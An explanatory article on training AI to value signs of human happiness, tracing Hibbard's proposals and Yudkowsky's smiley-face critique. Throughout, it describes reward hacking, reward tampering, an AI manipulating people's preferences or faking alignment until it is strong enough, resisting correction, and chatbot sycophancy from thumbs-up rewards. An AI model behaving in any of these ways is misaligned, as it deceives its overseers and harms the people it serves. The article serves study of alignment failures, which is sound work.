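# Training AI to Value Signs of Human Happiness: Smiles, Reported Satisfaction and How They Fail

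## What is an AI that values signs of happiness?

A *sign of happiness* is anything observable that usually accompanies happiness, such as a smile, a cheerful voice or a good rating on a survey. An AI that values signs of happiness has the goal of producing them. Cameras and microphones can't detect happiness itself, so anyone who wants an AI to make people happy has to give it something observable to aim at.

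In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early version of an AI that values signs of happiness. He wanted engineers to teach simple machines to recognise happy people, then build what those machines learned into far more intelligent ones as their basic emotion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the plan in *Magical Categories* because he expected such a machine to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Their disagreement is about how far signs of happiness can diverge from happiness itself once a powerful machine starts producing them on purpose.

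### Learning from smiles

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to look after a patient. The robot can fetch water, move pillows, play music and talk. Nobody can write down rules for everything that makes a patient content, so the engineers give the robot a camera and award it one point for every minute the patient smiles. At first the robot acts more or less at random. It plays an old record, the patient smiles, and the training software makes it a little more likely to play records in similar circumstances. It opens the curtains at five in the morning, earns nothing, and the software makes it a little less likely to do that again. Over many thousands of tries, the robot increasingly does whatever earned points.

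Engineers call this procedure *reinforcement learning*, and the score is the *reward*. The software that hands out the points is the reward function, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as an object that turns information about the state of the world into a real number for the learner to maximise. The robot usually maximises a running total in which later points count for less:

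r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a smile ten steps away counts for about a third of a smile now; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) recommends a γ close to 1, so that people's judgement of long-term consequences carries weight. A care robot with a low γ has little incentive to coax the patient through painful exercises that will let her walk in the spring.

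The camera only records pixels, though, so the system needs a *recogniser* to identify smiles before it can compute a score. A recogniser is a trained model that judges whether an example belongs to a category. Engineers collect photographs, people label each one "smile" or "no smile", and software adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a definition of a smile, so when the examples don't settle a case, the answer depends on how the model generalises.

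The engineers care whether the patient is well, and they use the smile as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for wellbeing. The proxy works while the robot has limited abilities, because it can get smiles only in ordinary, kind ways. A more capable robot may find other ways. Earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended is called *reward hacking*, and real machines do it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts a well-known experiment in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object when it had not.

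An AI's reward is different from its goal. A robot that earned points for smiles has acquired the habits that earned them, which may or may not amount to a steady pursuit of smiles. Other machines have an explicit goal. They predict the result of each possible action and take the one with the highest predicted score. Hibbard's 2001 column contains both designs, since Hibbard also wanted machines to learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values. The worry about faked signs is greatest for machines that plan, because they can find ways to produce the sign that never occurred in training.

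### What each sign records

Smiles are the most familiar of several possible signs of happiness. The table lists the signs that proposals and working systems use, what a machine detects for each, and what someone still has to infer.

| Sign | What a machine records | What remains a matter of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The shape and movement of the features in an image or video | Whether a feeling lies behind the expression |
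| Voice | Pitch, pace, loudness, laughter | Whether the speaker is cheerful or only polite |
| Body | Posture, gestures, movements of the head | Which feeling the movement expresses |
| Survey answer | The number or word a person chooses when asked about a mood or a life | Whether the person judged carefully and answered frankly |
| Rating | Approval or disapproval of one thing, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply | Whether the thing did the person any good afterwards |
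| Brain activity | Electrical signals or blood flow in particular regions | Whether the activity is pleasure or something close to it, such as craving |

Hibbard's column lists the face, voice and body as signs of happiness, and adds health and wealth as measures of how well a life is going. A machine can read all of these continuously without interrupting anyone. A survey answer or a rating takes the person some effort, but it includes their own judgment, which a smile may not. In his later book, Hibbard switches to judgments of this kind, but nobody has to fill in a survey. The machine builds a detailed model of each person, asks the modelled person to score recent experience between 0 and 1, and averages the scores over everyone.

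Brain activity is an ambiguous sign of happiness, even though it seems the most direct. An AI that read the wrong signal could measure how much a person wants something instead of how happy they are. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, points to evidence that reward in the brain is distinct from pleasure, in that stimulation may drive a person to seek more of it without making them feel happy.

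### Four ways the sign and the good come apart

Between the pixels and a patient who is doing well there are several links, and each can break separately.

The recogniser may *count things that are not people*. A photograph of a smiling grandchild, propped in front of the robot's camera, could keep earning it points. In an example from Yudkowsky, the training data contains three smiles, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the machine, now far more capable, has to sort a new batch that includes a real smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. It could group the molecular faces with the smiles or leave them out, and either way of sorting would fit every training example. The engineers want them left out, but nothing in the training data shows this. Hibbard replied that any recogniser good enough for a super-intelligent machine would easily tell the difference.

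Even if a recogniser accepted only living human faces and never made a mistake, a real person could still show the sign without the feeling. People do this every day at work and with family, and a machine could cause it with a threat or with a drug that stiffens the facial muscles. Yudkowsky imagines a system that behaves well while it is too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers, and later wires human faces into permanent smiles. Real feelings are also harder to recognise than acted ones. *Mind-reading machines*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an older system that inferred mental states from facial expressions and head gestures in video. It was right 90% of the time on clips of actors and 65% of the time on people who were not actors. The lower score still put it level with the top 6% of a panel of 20 human judges, or about one person, so the drop is probably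 not peculiar to the machine.

In another case, the person *has the feeling but not a good life*. The robot puts heroin in the drip, the patient feels wonderful, and the smile is sincere. Alignment Forum's page extends the case to a whole civilisation that robots feed and maintain in bliss, with as much happiness as possible but no art, love or scientific discovery. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what makes a life good, which philosophers have long disputed. Hedonists hold that only pleasure does, so a strict hedonist would call this case a success, provided the pleasure is real and lasts. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism with his experience machine, a device that would give people any experiences they liked while cutting them off from reality. If people have good reason to refuse it, then something besides pleasant experience matters to them. Most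 of the writers who worry about AI and happiness side with Nozick, and their argument is weaker against readers who do not.

Last, a machine can *change the person so that she is easily satisfied*. This case is the hardest to judge, because nothing need be missing by her present standards. She says she is pleased and would score her life at 1 out of 1, but the machine changed the standards she is using. Hibbard came to accept that his own proposal had this flaw. He writes in the 2015 book that it may cause machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness, and he gives the example of a machine that first earns its reward by helping a man and then operates on the man's brain to get the reward regardless. He also wants to remove any incentive to create new people who are easier to please. Yet people change all the time through schooling, friendship and age, and they often welcome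 it. A rule against every influence on what people want would forbid teaching. Hibbard himself thinks it would be a catastrophe for machines to go on serving our old values after we have outgrown them.

It is useful to keep the four apart because they need different fixes. A better recogniser can rule out photographs and molecular faces. Reading the voice and the brain as well as the face makes it harder for a paralysed smile to count as a happy one. Neither solves the case of the patient on heroin, and an AI that measured satisfaction perfectly would favour the brain surgery. Totals and averages create a further problem, which does not come from misreading any one person. Hibbard noted in 2001 that a machine that maximises average happiness might find that the deaths of unhappy people raise the average.

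### Two meanings of wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported putting wires into the brains of rats and giving them a lever that sent a current through the wires. When the wire was in certain places, the rats worked hard to press the lever. In later experiments, rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation. The science fiction writer Larry Niven named the practice *wireheading* in a 1969 novella, and AI researchers later adopted the word for two quite different things.

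An AI that values signs of happiness can fail by tampering with its own reward. A care robot, for example, could find the file that stores its smile points and write in the largest number the file will hold. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a short argument that a reward-maximising agent would do this kind of thing, which Hibbard's book sets out. In the argument, the agent has access to a "delusion box" that can replace whatever it observes, including its reward. P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box works, the reward inside the box is 1, and the average reward from honest work is r, which is less than 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Declining it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward if the box didn't work. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work yields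 0.8, that threshold is about 83%, and an agent can raise P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

Small trained agents do something similar. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), researchers gave agents an internal signal that rewarded them for relieving their own "needs", with a provable cap on the total reward. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs but left the task undone, although solving it was the better policy at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal got the agents to return to the task. This is good evidence that capping a reward does not stop agents from pursuing it at the expense of their task, but the experiments covered only two tasks and small agents, so it is unclear how widely the result applies. Others doubt that capable systems will seize their own reward at all, as AISafety.info's introductory article *What is “wireheading”?*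 notes.

The other meaning of *wireheading* is producing pleasure in a person directly, by electrode or drug, without improving the life that pleasure normally reflects. AISafety.info describes thought experiments in which somebody tells a powerful AI to make humans happy and it fills them with heroin, or finds some other way to make them feel good without most of what makes life worth living. The two failures would affect a patient very differently. A robot that has rewritten its own score has no further use for the patient and may stop, or, if it is powerful, may act to keep anyone from correcting the file. A robot that wireheads people still needs them, so it will keep them alive and supplied with whatever produces the pleasure.

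Tampering with the reward and altering the person are harder to tell apart when a person supplies the reward. If a robot earns points when a patient presses a button, it can raise its score by influencing the patient. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes this sort of wireheading as a change in the user's preferences that leaves the AI system unchanged. *Defining AI wireheading* notes that it is fairly clear what wireheading means for a human, but much less clear what it means for an AI. A workable rule is to ask what the AI altered. If it altered its own record of points, the failure is *reward tampering*. Altering the person is the danger that comes with valuing signs of happiness, and it can happen even when the reward function works correctly.

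### Why the question is live

Companies adjust chatbots partly by how pleased their users seem, although a hospital robot that is rewarded for smiles and could perform brain surgery to get them is only hypothetical. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like the answers among the considerations behind ChatGPT's reward signals, along with whether the answers are correct and safe. An update in April 2025 added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier and shorter statement, also mentions that OpenAI uses these buttons in teaching its models.

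BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that total across all the company's products in July 2026, and by September OpenAI put ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion users a week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cautions that the count can include the same person more than once, for instance somebody with two accounts. Even after a large allowance for double counting, hundreds of millions of people have access to those buttons. The April 2025 update made the model flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release.

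## Who proposed AI that values human happiness, and how would it work?

Bill Hibbard came to the subject from computer graphics. *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists him as principal author of three open-source visualisation systems. His 2001 column in *Computer Graphics*, where he normally wrote about visualisation, condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), that he published the following year as *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

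Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought they would develop in the servers that run the internet. Because a network becomes more valuable as it connects more people, he predicted that one machine, or a few, would dominate and talk privately with billions of people. He thought such a machine would find people their ideal partners and almost never lose money on the stock market, and that we would understand its mind about as well as our pets understand ours. Since nobody could check its reasoning, his safety plan depends on what it values.

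### Emotions instead of laws

The best-known safety plan at the time was Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots, which he introduced in fiction in 1942: a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Hibbard thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the laws would protect nobody if machines judged their own cases, while the number and difficulty of the cases would overwhelm human judges.

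He wanted to give machines emotions instead, in a sense he took from research on learning. An emotion, for him, was whatever plays the part of the reward when an animal or a machine learns. The emotion he chose was love, which he defined as wanting people to be happy and prosper. The column describes how to build it:

1. Engineers train a fairly simple machine to tell happiness from unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
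2. They build the finished recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as a fixed part of its design. Happy people then reinforce whatever that machine has been doing, and unhappy people discourage it.
3. The intelligent machine learns to predict how happy people will be in the future, much as trading programs predict share prices. It uses the predictions as values too.
4. It also learns to predict health, wealth and other measures of the quality of life, and values those.

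Yudkowsky aimed his smiley-face objection at the hard-wired recogniser, but the machine's predictions would affect its behaviour at least as much. A machine that responded only to the faces in front of it would give a child sweets whenever she cried, while one that could predict would also take the later toothache into account.

A chess player who loses on move 40 may have gone wrong on move 12. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is hard, and researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Animal brains have a known mechanism for it that works when the reward comes soon and at a predictable time. In the 2002 paper, Hibbard suggested that consciousness extends this mechanism, because a mind that can imagine events that aren't happening can consider a cause and its remote effect together and learn from them. His machines would simulate how people affect one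 another across whole societies, and so learn to weigh immediate gratification against lasting happiness. The design doesn't depend on this speculative theory of consciousness, only on a good enough model of the world.

The first machines would learn most of what they knew from human teachers, and they would be good students because they wanted to please. They would also learn from those teachers how to balance one person's happiness against another's, so Hibbard wanted the teachers to be sane people with good will towards others. In a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2003) asked that they be screened as people who control major weapons are. The design leaves its hardest moral question, whose happiness should give way when two people want incompatible things, to the choice of teachers.

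### A mother's love

Short accounts of Hibbard's design often leave out his warnings. One was that a machine could raise average happiness by letting unhappy people die. This concern led him to model the right attitude on a mother who, he wrote, values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

He left out a mother's desire to be with the person she loves. He thought this desire could be dangerous in a machine, because some people, like Greta Garbo, want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract company without forcing itself on anyone. This is cleverer than rewarding contact, but a chatbot that people find hard to stop using would also earn a high reward.

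He warned most firmly that machines must have no values in their own interests. Natural selection made animals selfish, and he saw no reason to repeat this in a machine whose thoughts we couldn't follow. He still expected a machine to derive some interests of its own from its wish to serve people. For example, it would want to make its simulations more accurate because better predictions would help it make people happy. In 2002 he judged these derived interests safe because they were subordinate to human ones.

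This is the weakest step in the early design, because a machine that needs computing power to serve people better has a reason to take it from people using it for something else. Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) addressed the problem by allowing a machine to expand its computing resources only if its simulations predicted a net gain in human happiness. This rule helps, but it still relies on the machine's own prediction.

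With Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in mind, he also argued that people must in return accept responsibility for the happiness of the machines they create, since it would be unsafe to let the machines pursue their own happiness.

### Making builders comply

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard predicted that, left to themselves, corporations would build powerful machines to value profit and governments would build them to value political and military power, rather than to love people. He criticised the guidelines of the Singularity Institute, the organisation behind Yudkowsky's early work, for relying on words such as "valid" and "good" without rigorous standards for them, so that a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

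Hibbard (2003) posted a draft regulation three days after Yudkowsky challenged him to name one that could be enforced. It would require any artifact that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, and experts in human behaviour to train the happiness recogniser. He guessed that N should be 10¹⁵, hoping this was high enough to exempt ordinary uses such as weather prediction. Single AI chips now exceed that figure in low-precision arithmetic, so the rule would cover far more machines today than he had in mind.

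Hibbard offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. The word "initial" leaves a gap in both schemes. Hibbard believed that students learn new emotions derived from the ones they start with, so an inspector could verify a machine's starting values and still not know what it would come to value after years of teaching.

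### How the proposal changed

By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted to freeze the recogniser, because the world would change, especially once intelligent machines were at work in it, and people might alter their bodies in ways that made what the machine had learned about faces useless. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* divides the machine into two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded when people are happy by the standards the first set has learned.

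An advantage of the separation is that the recognising part is rewarded only when people agree with it, not when they are happy, so it has no incentive to find happiness everywhere. But the acting part deals with the same people whose agreement trains the recogniser, and it could raise its score by changing what they are willing to call happiness, the flaw that Hibbard later conceded. The loop also depends on how the machine currently identifies humans. If it wrongly leaves out patients who can't move or speak, they have no say in correcting the mistake.

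In the 2004 paper, Hibbard also proposed counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score, so that the machine would not gain from the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and one person scores 0.8 and another −0.6, for an average of 0.1. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 0.8. If she is still counted, at −1, the average falls to −0.1, so the machine has a reason to keep her alive. But every new person who will one day die would add a permanent −1, so a machine that added up everyone's happiness over the long term would have a reason to discourage births. This problem would disappear if technology let people live indefinitely, as Hibbard expected.

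A year later Hibbard replaced happiness in the moment with long-term life satisfaction. He had in mind the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who chase immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while people with a purpose outside their own pleasure do. He also drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would want to do as much as possible for whoever was worst off. Hibbard therefore said machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy. He saw at once that if some people are unhappy whatever anyone does, a machine could spend all its efforts on them and neglect everyone else.

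Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, makes the milder proposal that unhappiness should count more heavily than happiness. If a machine can either make one miserable person slightly better off or do the same for a thousand people who are a little unhappy, a strict Rawlsian machine must help the one, while a machine that gives misery ten times the weight of mild unhappiness will help the thousand. Hibbard gives no weights and leaves such details to a democratic political process.

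Hibbard's 2008 version is a bargain. Anyone who wants much greater than normal intelligence, whether a machine or a person with an enhanced brain, must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In 2001 he had asked machines to love only *humans*. People would still judge their own lives. He considered writing a formula for well-being but decided that letting each person express it in their own happiness best respected freedom. Machines would keep relearning what counts as a person and as an emotion from the general human consensus.

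Not all his critics took these revisions into account. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that still quoted the 2001 plan, and Hibbard (2006) wrote to ask him to criticise the newer papers instead.

Hibbard had few obvious predecessors. He cited David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* for the idea of using happiness as the measure of well-being. Pearce wanted to abolish suffering and maximise happiness by changing human biology, whereas Hibbard wanted to put the goal into a machine.

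### AI mothers

The idea of a motherly AI came up again in August 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton thought companies were wasting their time trying to keep AI submissive. He argued that any smart AI that acts on its own would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control, and would manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

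Hibbard used the mother as a model of fairness, a parent who looks after each child according to need, while Hinton is interested in power and how the weaker party can get its way. Hibbard also thought that the self-interest a machine derived from serving people would be harmless, while Hinton thinks derived interests are the main danger, even in a machine with an innocent goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide because they want a better world to live in. Hinton complains that AI at present mainly pursues the goal we give it rather than our well-being.

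Hinton's proposal is much less specific than Hibbard's. It doesn't specify a training signal, a rule for dividing care among billions of people, or what a caring machine should do when people want things that are bad for them. Hinton told the conference that he wasn't sure how to do it technically. Zhao (2025) records his fullest description: a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing, and most importantly she genuinely cares. The first two, a sign of unhappiness and a reward for responding to it, are close to Hibbard's design. A mother with only these two motives could stop the crying with a sedative. Genuine care would rule that out, but nobody knows how to build it.

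Hinton argues that the care might last because most superintelligent AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the maternal instinct, since they wouldn't want us to die. Yudkowsky had raised the problem with Hibbard in 2002, arguing that a system driven by reinforcement would delete its own reinforcement machinery as soon as it could modify itself. Hibbard (2002) replied that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner with no model of the world. But a model of the world only helps the machine foresee what a change would do. A machine that judges the change by its present concern for people will keep that concern, while one that judges by how much reward it will collect has a strong reason to make the reward easier to get. Hinton's argument therefore works only for a machine that already cares in the right way. He seems aware of this, since in October 2026 he questioned whether developers could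 make a protective disposition survive in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

Others in the field dislike the mother-and-baby model itself. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of modern AI and a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN it was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her point is strong, because a baby influences its mother but doesn't decide how it lives. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values.

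In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested building AI that cares for sentient life. This would include animals, which Hibbard's 2001 design helped only if their welfare made people happy. The AI would have to decide which beings are sentient, and there is no human consensus on that question to train it with. If the AI were itself sentient, it would also care about its own interests, which Hibbard had wanted to rule out.

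## Why did critics expect smiley faces instead of happy people?

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about Hibbard's plan on public mailing lists from 2002 to 2006, and Yudkowsky returned to it in his 2008 essay. He first objected in December 2002, asking Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake by its programmers. By the following spring he had a more basic worry, that a machine built to Hibbard's plan wouldn't pursue happiness at all.

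### A drug, a mannequin and a tape recording

On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard's draft regulation, which defined happiness by people's faces, voices and body language. He wrote that a euphoria drug would meet this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The mannequins are tiny because a machine that maximizes the number of happy faces can make more of them from the same material if each one is small. If a mannequin weighed a millionth of a gram, the material in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 billion.

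He added that nobody would see the failure coming, because the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

Hibbard answered the next morning. He said a machine that only reacted to the nearest face might settle for drugged people or dolls, but he didn't consider such a machine intelligent. An intelligent machine, with a model of the world, would learn that happy people tend to have loving families, friends, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. It would then try to give people the things that go with happiness and protect them from loneliness, hunger and addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing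 her with a doll and a tape recording.

This is a good reply to the objection about a drug that wears off, since a machine that looks years ahead would count the misery that follows. It is a much weaker reply to a drug that never wears off, and no reply to mannequins, which have no later misery to predict. The example of his wife also weakens his argument. He would refuse the recording because he loves her and can hear in her voice how she is, so the sound can't be what he fundamentally values, whereas a machine whose score came from the sound would have no reason to refuse.

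Hibbard made a better argument in the same message. A baby's love for its mother begins with warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and grows much richer as the baby learns about her. If machines learned in the same way, a reward for smiles might produce real concern for people. Yudkowsky answered comparisons of this kind with an analogy to fur. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. Similarly, children become kind in a kind home because evolution equipped them to respond to kindness. A machine without that equipment could have the same upbringing and not become kind. Neither man had any evidence about how a learning machine would develop, so they did not settle this part of the argument.

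Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's objection would rule out every goal tied to something observable. That is largely true, and it is a drawback, because an inspector can check whether a machine responds to faces but can't easily check whether it pursues "the good". Yudkowsky accepted this drawback and said he would ban Hibbard's design if his job were to pass regulations. Hibbard retorted that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

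A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) set out his alternative in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act on those wishes where they agree. He also warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal it could meet by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

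### A galaxy of smiley faces

By 2006, Yudkowsky had extended the scenario from the solar system to the galaxy. In his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom was co-editing, he asked whether a neural network trained according to Hibbard's plan would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. He suggested that if it did, and a superintelligence used that network to decide what was good, the galaxy might fill up with molecular smileys.

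Hibbard replied on 5 June that a recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would not mistake a smiley for a human face. He made the point more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a page for readers of the chapter, where he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

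Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard the next day, arguing that people call a mistake stupid when the result is far from what they themselves wanted. The smileys look stupid to us because we wanted happy people, but the machine's code is the machine itself, not an instruction it can question or refuse. It will produce whatever its code counts as a smile. Training wouldn't correct the error either. While the machine is young, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns count for very little against trillions of smileys.

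Six days later, Yudkowsky sent Hibbard a longer answer that distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. A computer can easily tell that a photograph of a tank differs from a photograph of an empty wood, because the two are different strings of ones and zeros. Classifying them requires deciding which differences matter, and the photographs don't contain that information. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but he denied that it would therefore put them in different categories.

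Hibbard answered that people depend on shared categories and agree on them well enough to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn those categories if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. Some cases would remain ambiguous, but people agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being.

Much of Hibbard's reply is right, since people's categories are facts about people and a capable machine can learn them. But the reply fits his newer design better than the one Yudkowsky was attacking. The 2001 plan fixed its smile recogniser in advance, so the recogniser would be only as good as the simple machine that learned it, however intelligent the AI using it became. The contradiction Hibbard complained of therefore disappears, because one part of the AI could be able to control a galaxy while a separate part misjudged smiles.

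Hibbard's 2004 design, in which the recogniser goes on learning from human agreement, is harder to attack in this way. Yudkowsky responded by applying the same objection to the agreement. He argued that the newer machine would make tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces, and would treat them as people agreeing with it. Hibbard again answered that people can tell a loudspeaker from a person, and that a machine that learns from them will too.

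### Three smiles and a molecular face

Yudkowsky published *Magical Categories* on 24 August 2008. The title is his name for the mistake, which he saw throughout the field, of expecting a simple word such as "happy" or "good" to convey everything its user meant. The essay argues against Hibbard that examples can't determine a category, and separately that a machine with exactly the right category of smile would still be a disaster.

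He had sent Hibbard an early version of the first argument in 2006 that used dogs instead of frowns. The table shows the full published version, with eleven labelled pictures, the eleven new things the AI meets once it is a superintelligence, and two ways of sorting them.

| | Smile | Not a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Smiles 1, 2 and 3 | Frowns 1, 2, 3 and 5; cats 1 and 2; boat 1; car 1 |
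| New things, sorted as the engineers would like | Smile 4 | Frowns 6 and 7; cats 3 and 4; galaxies 1 and 2; nanofactories 1 and 2; molecular smileys 1 and 2 |
| New things, sorted another way | Smile 4; molecular smileys 1 and 2 | Frowns 6 and 7; cats 3 and 4; galaxies 1 and 2; nanofactories 1 and 2 |

Both ways of sorting agree with every training picture, as do all the other ways of sorting the eleven new things. Each thing can go in either column, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sortings, and the engineers want one of them.

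The same arithmetic applies to any learner. If there are N possible pictures, and a category can include or exclude each one, there are 2ᴺ possible categories. Each label rules out half of the remaining categories, so k labels leave 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ. A picture of only four black-or-white pixels can take 16 forms, which gives 65,536 possible categories, and eleven labels still leave 32. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels square. In that case, N is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and subtracting even a billion labels from it makes no noticeable difference.

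The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some categories to others, determines which of the remaining categories it learns. A commenter on the essay objected that some categories are plainly better than others that fit the data equally well, and proposed choosing the simplest. This is a fair objection if the argument is read as inferring that a bad category is likely because so many categories are possible, since the same was true for every successful recogniser. The number of possible categories shows only that labels aren't enough without a suitable bias. Whether a real learner's bias suits human categories has to be tested by experiment, and deep learning has since supplied a good deal of evidence.

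Yudkowsky expected a poor match because he thought that categories like "smile", when they stand for something we want, depend more on our purposes than on any pattern in the pictures. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The same person would refuse to count a tiny, realistic sculpture of a smiling face as a success for an AI that is supposed to make people happy, because they now want something different from the category.

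New technology makes this worse by producing cases that nobody had to consider when the labels were made. His example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose feeding tube doctors removed in 2005 after years of legal conflict within her family. An AI that had studied living and dead people in ancient Greece would have no basis for deciding whether removing the tube was murder, since no ancient Greek was in that condition. Her case is also a problem for Hibbard's appeal to consensus, because people who shared a language and a legal system could not agree about it. A powerful machine could produce many cases that, unlike molecular smileys, people would find hard to judge.

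A more recent commenter suggested that the recogniser should have a third answer for things unlike anything in its training, and should ask a person about them. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in 2004, writing that a young AI too uncertain about what people want should call a programmer instead of guessing. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the recogniser detects the difference that matters. The commenter compared the recogniser to a colour-blind sorter, which can't flag an orange dot as strange if it has only recorded where dots are.

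### The tank story

To show that this happens in practice, Yudkowsky told a story that AI researchers had passed around for decades. The US Army wanted to detect camouflaged tanks, so researchers took 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone, and trained a neural network on 100 of them. The network classified the other 100 perfectly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

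Yudkowsky warned his readers that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in nearly every detail. In some, the network learned the angle of the shadows or how the film had been developed. In others, it had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The story probably began at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a question about early research on recognising tanks. Those researchers seem to have built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem.

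A less famous anecdote on the same page is better sourced. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled in 2011 that a friend in Italy had trained a machine to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one group tended to have a single whole note in the bottom corner of the page, where the other had four quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine was using this difference to tell them apart.

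The tank story therefore adds little to Yudkowsky's case, although the problem it describes is real. It also illustrates a different failure from the one he feared, because everyone noticed at once that the Pentagon's network was useless outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky feared a machine that would pass every test its engineers could run.

### When the recogniser is perfect

In his other argument, Yudkowsky grants that the AI has the concept Hibbard wanted, one that covers every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. Molecular smileys no longer count, because they aren't human, but the AI still has to choose how to get smiles.

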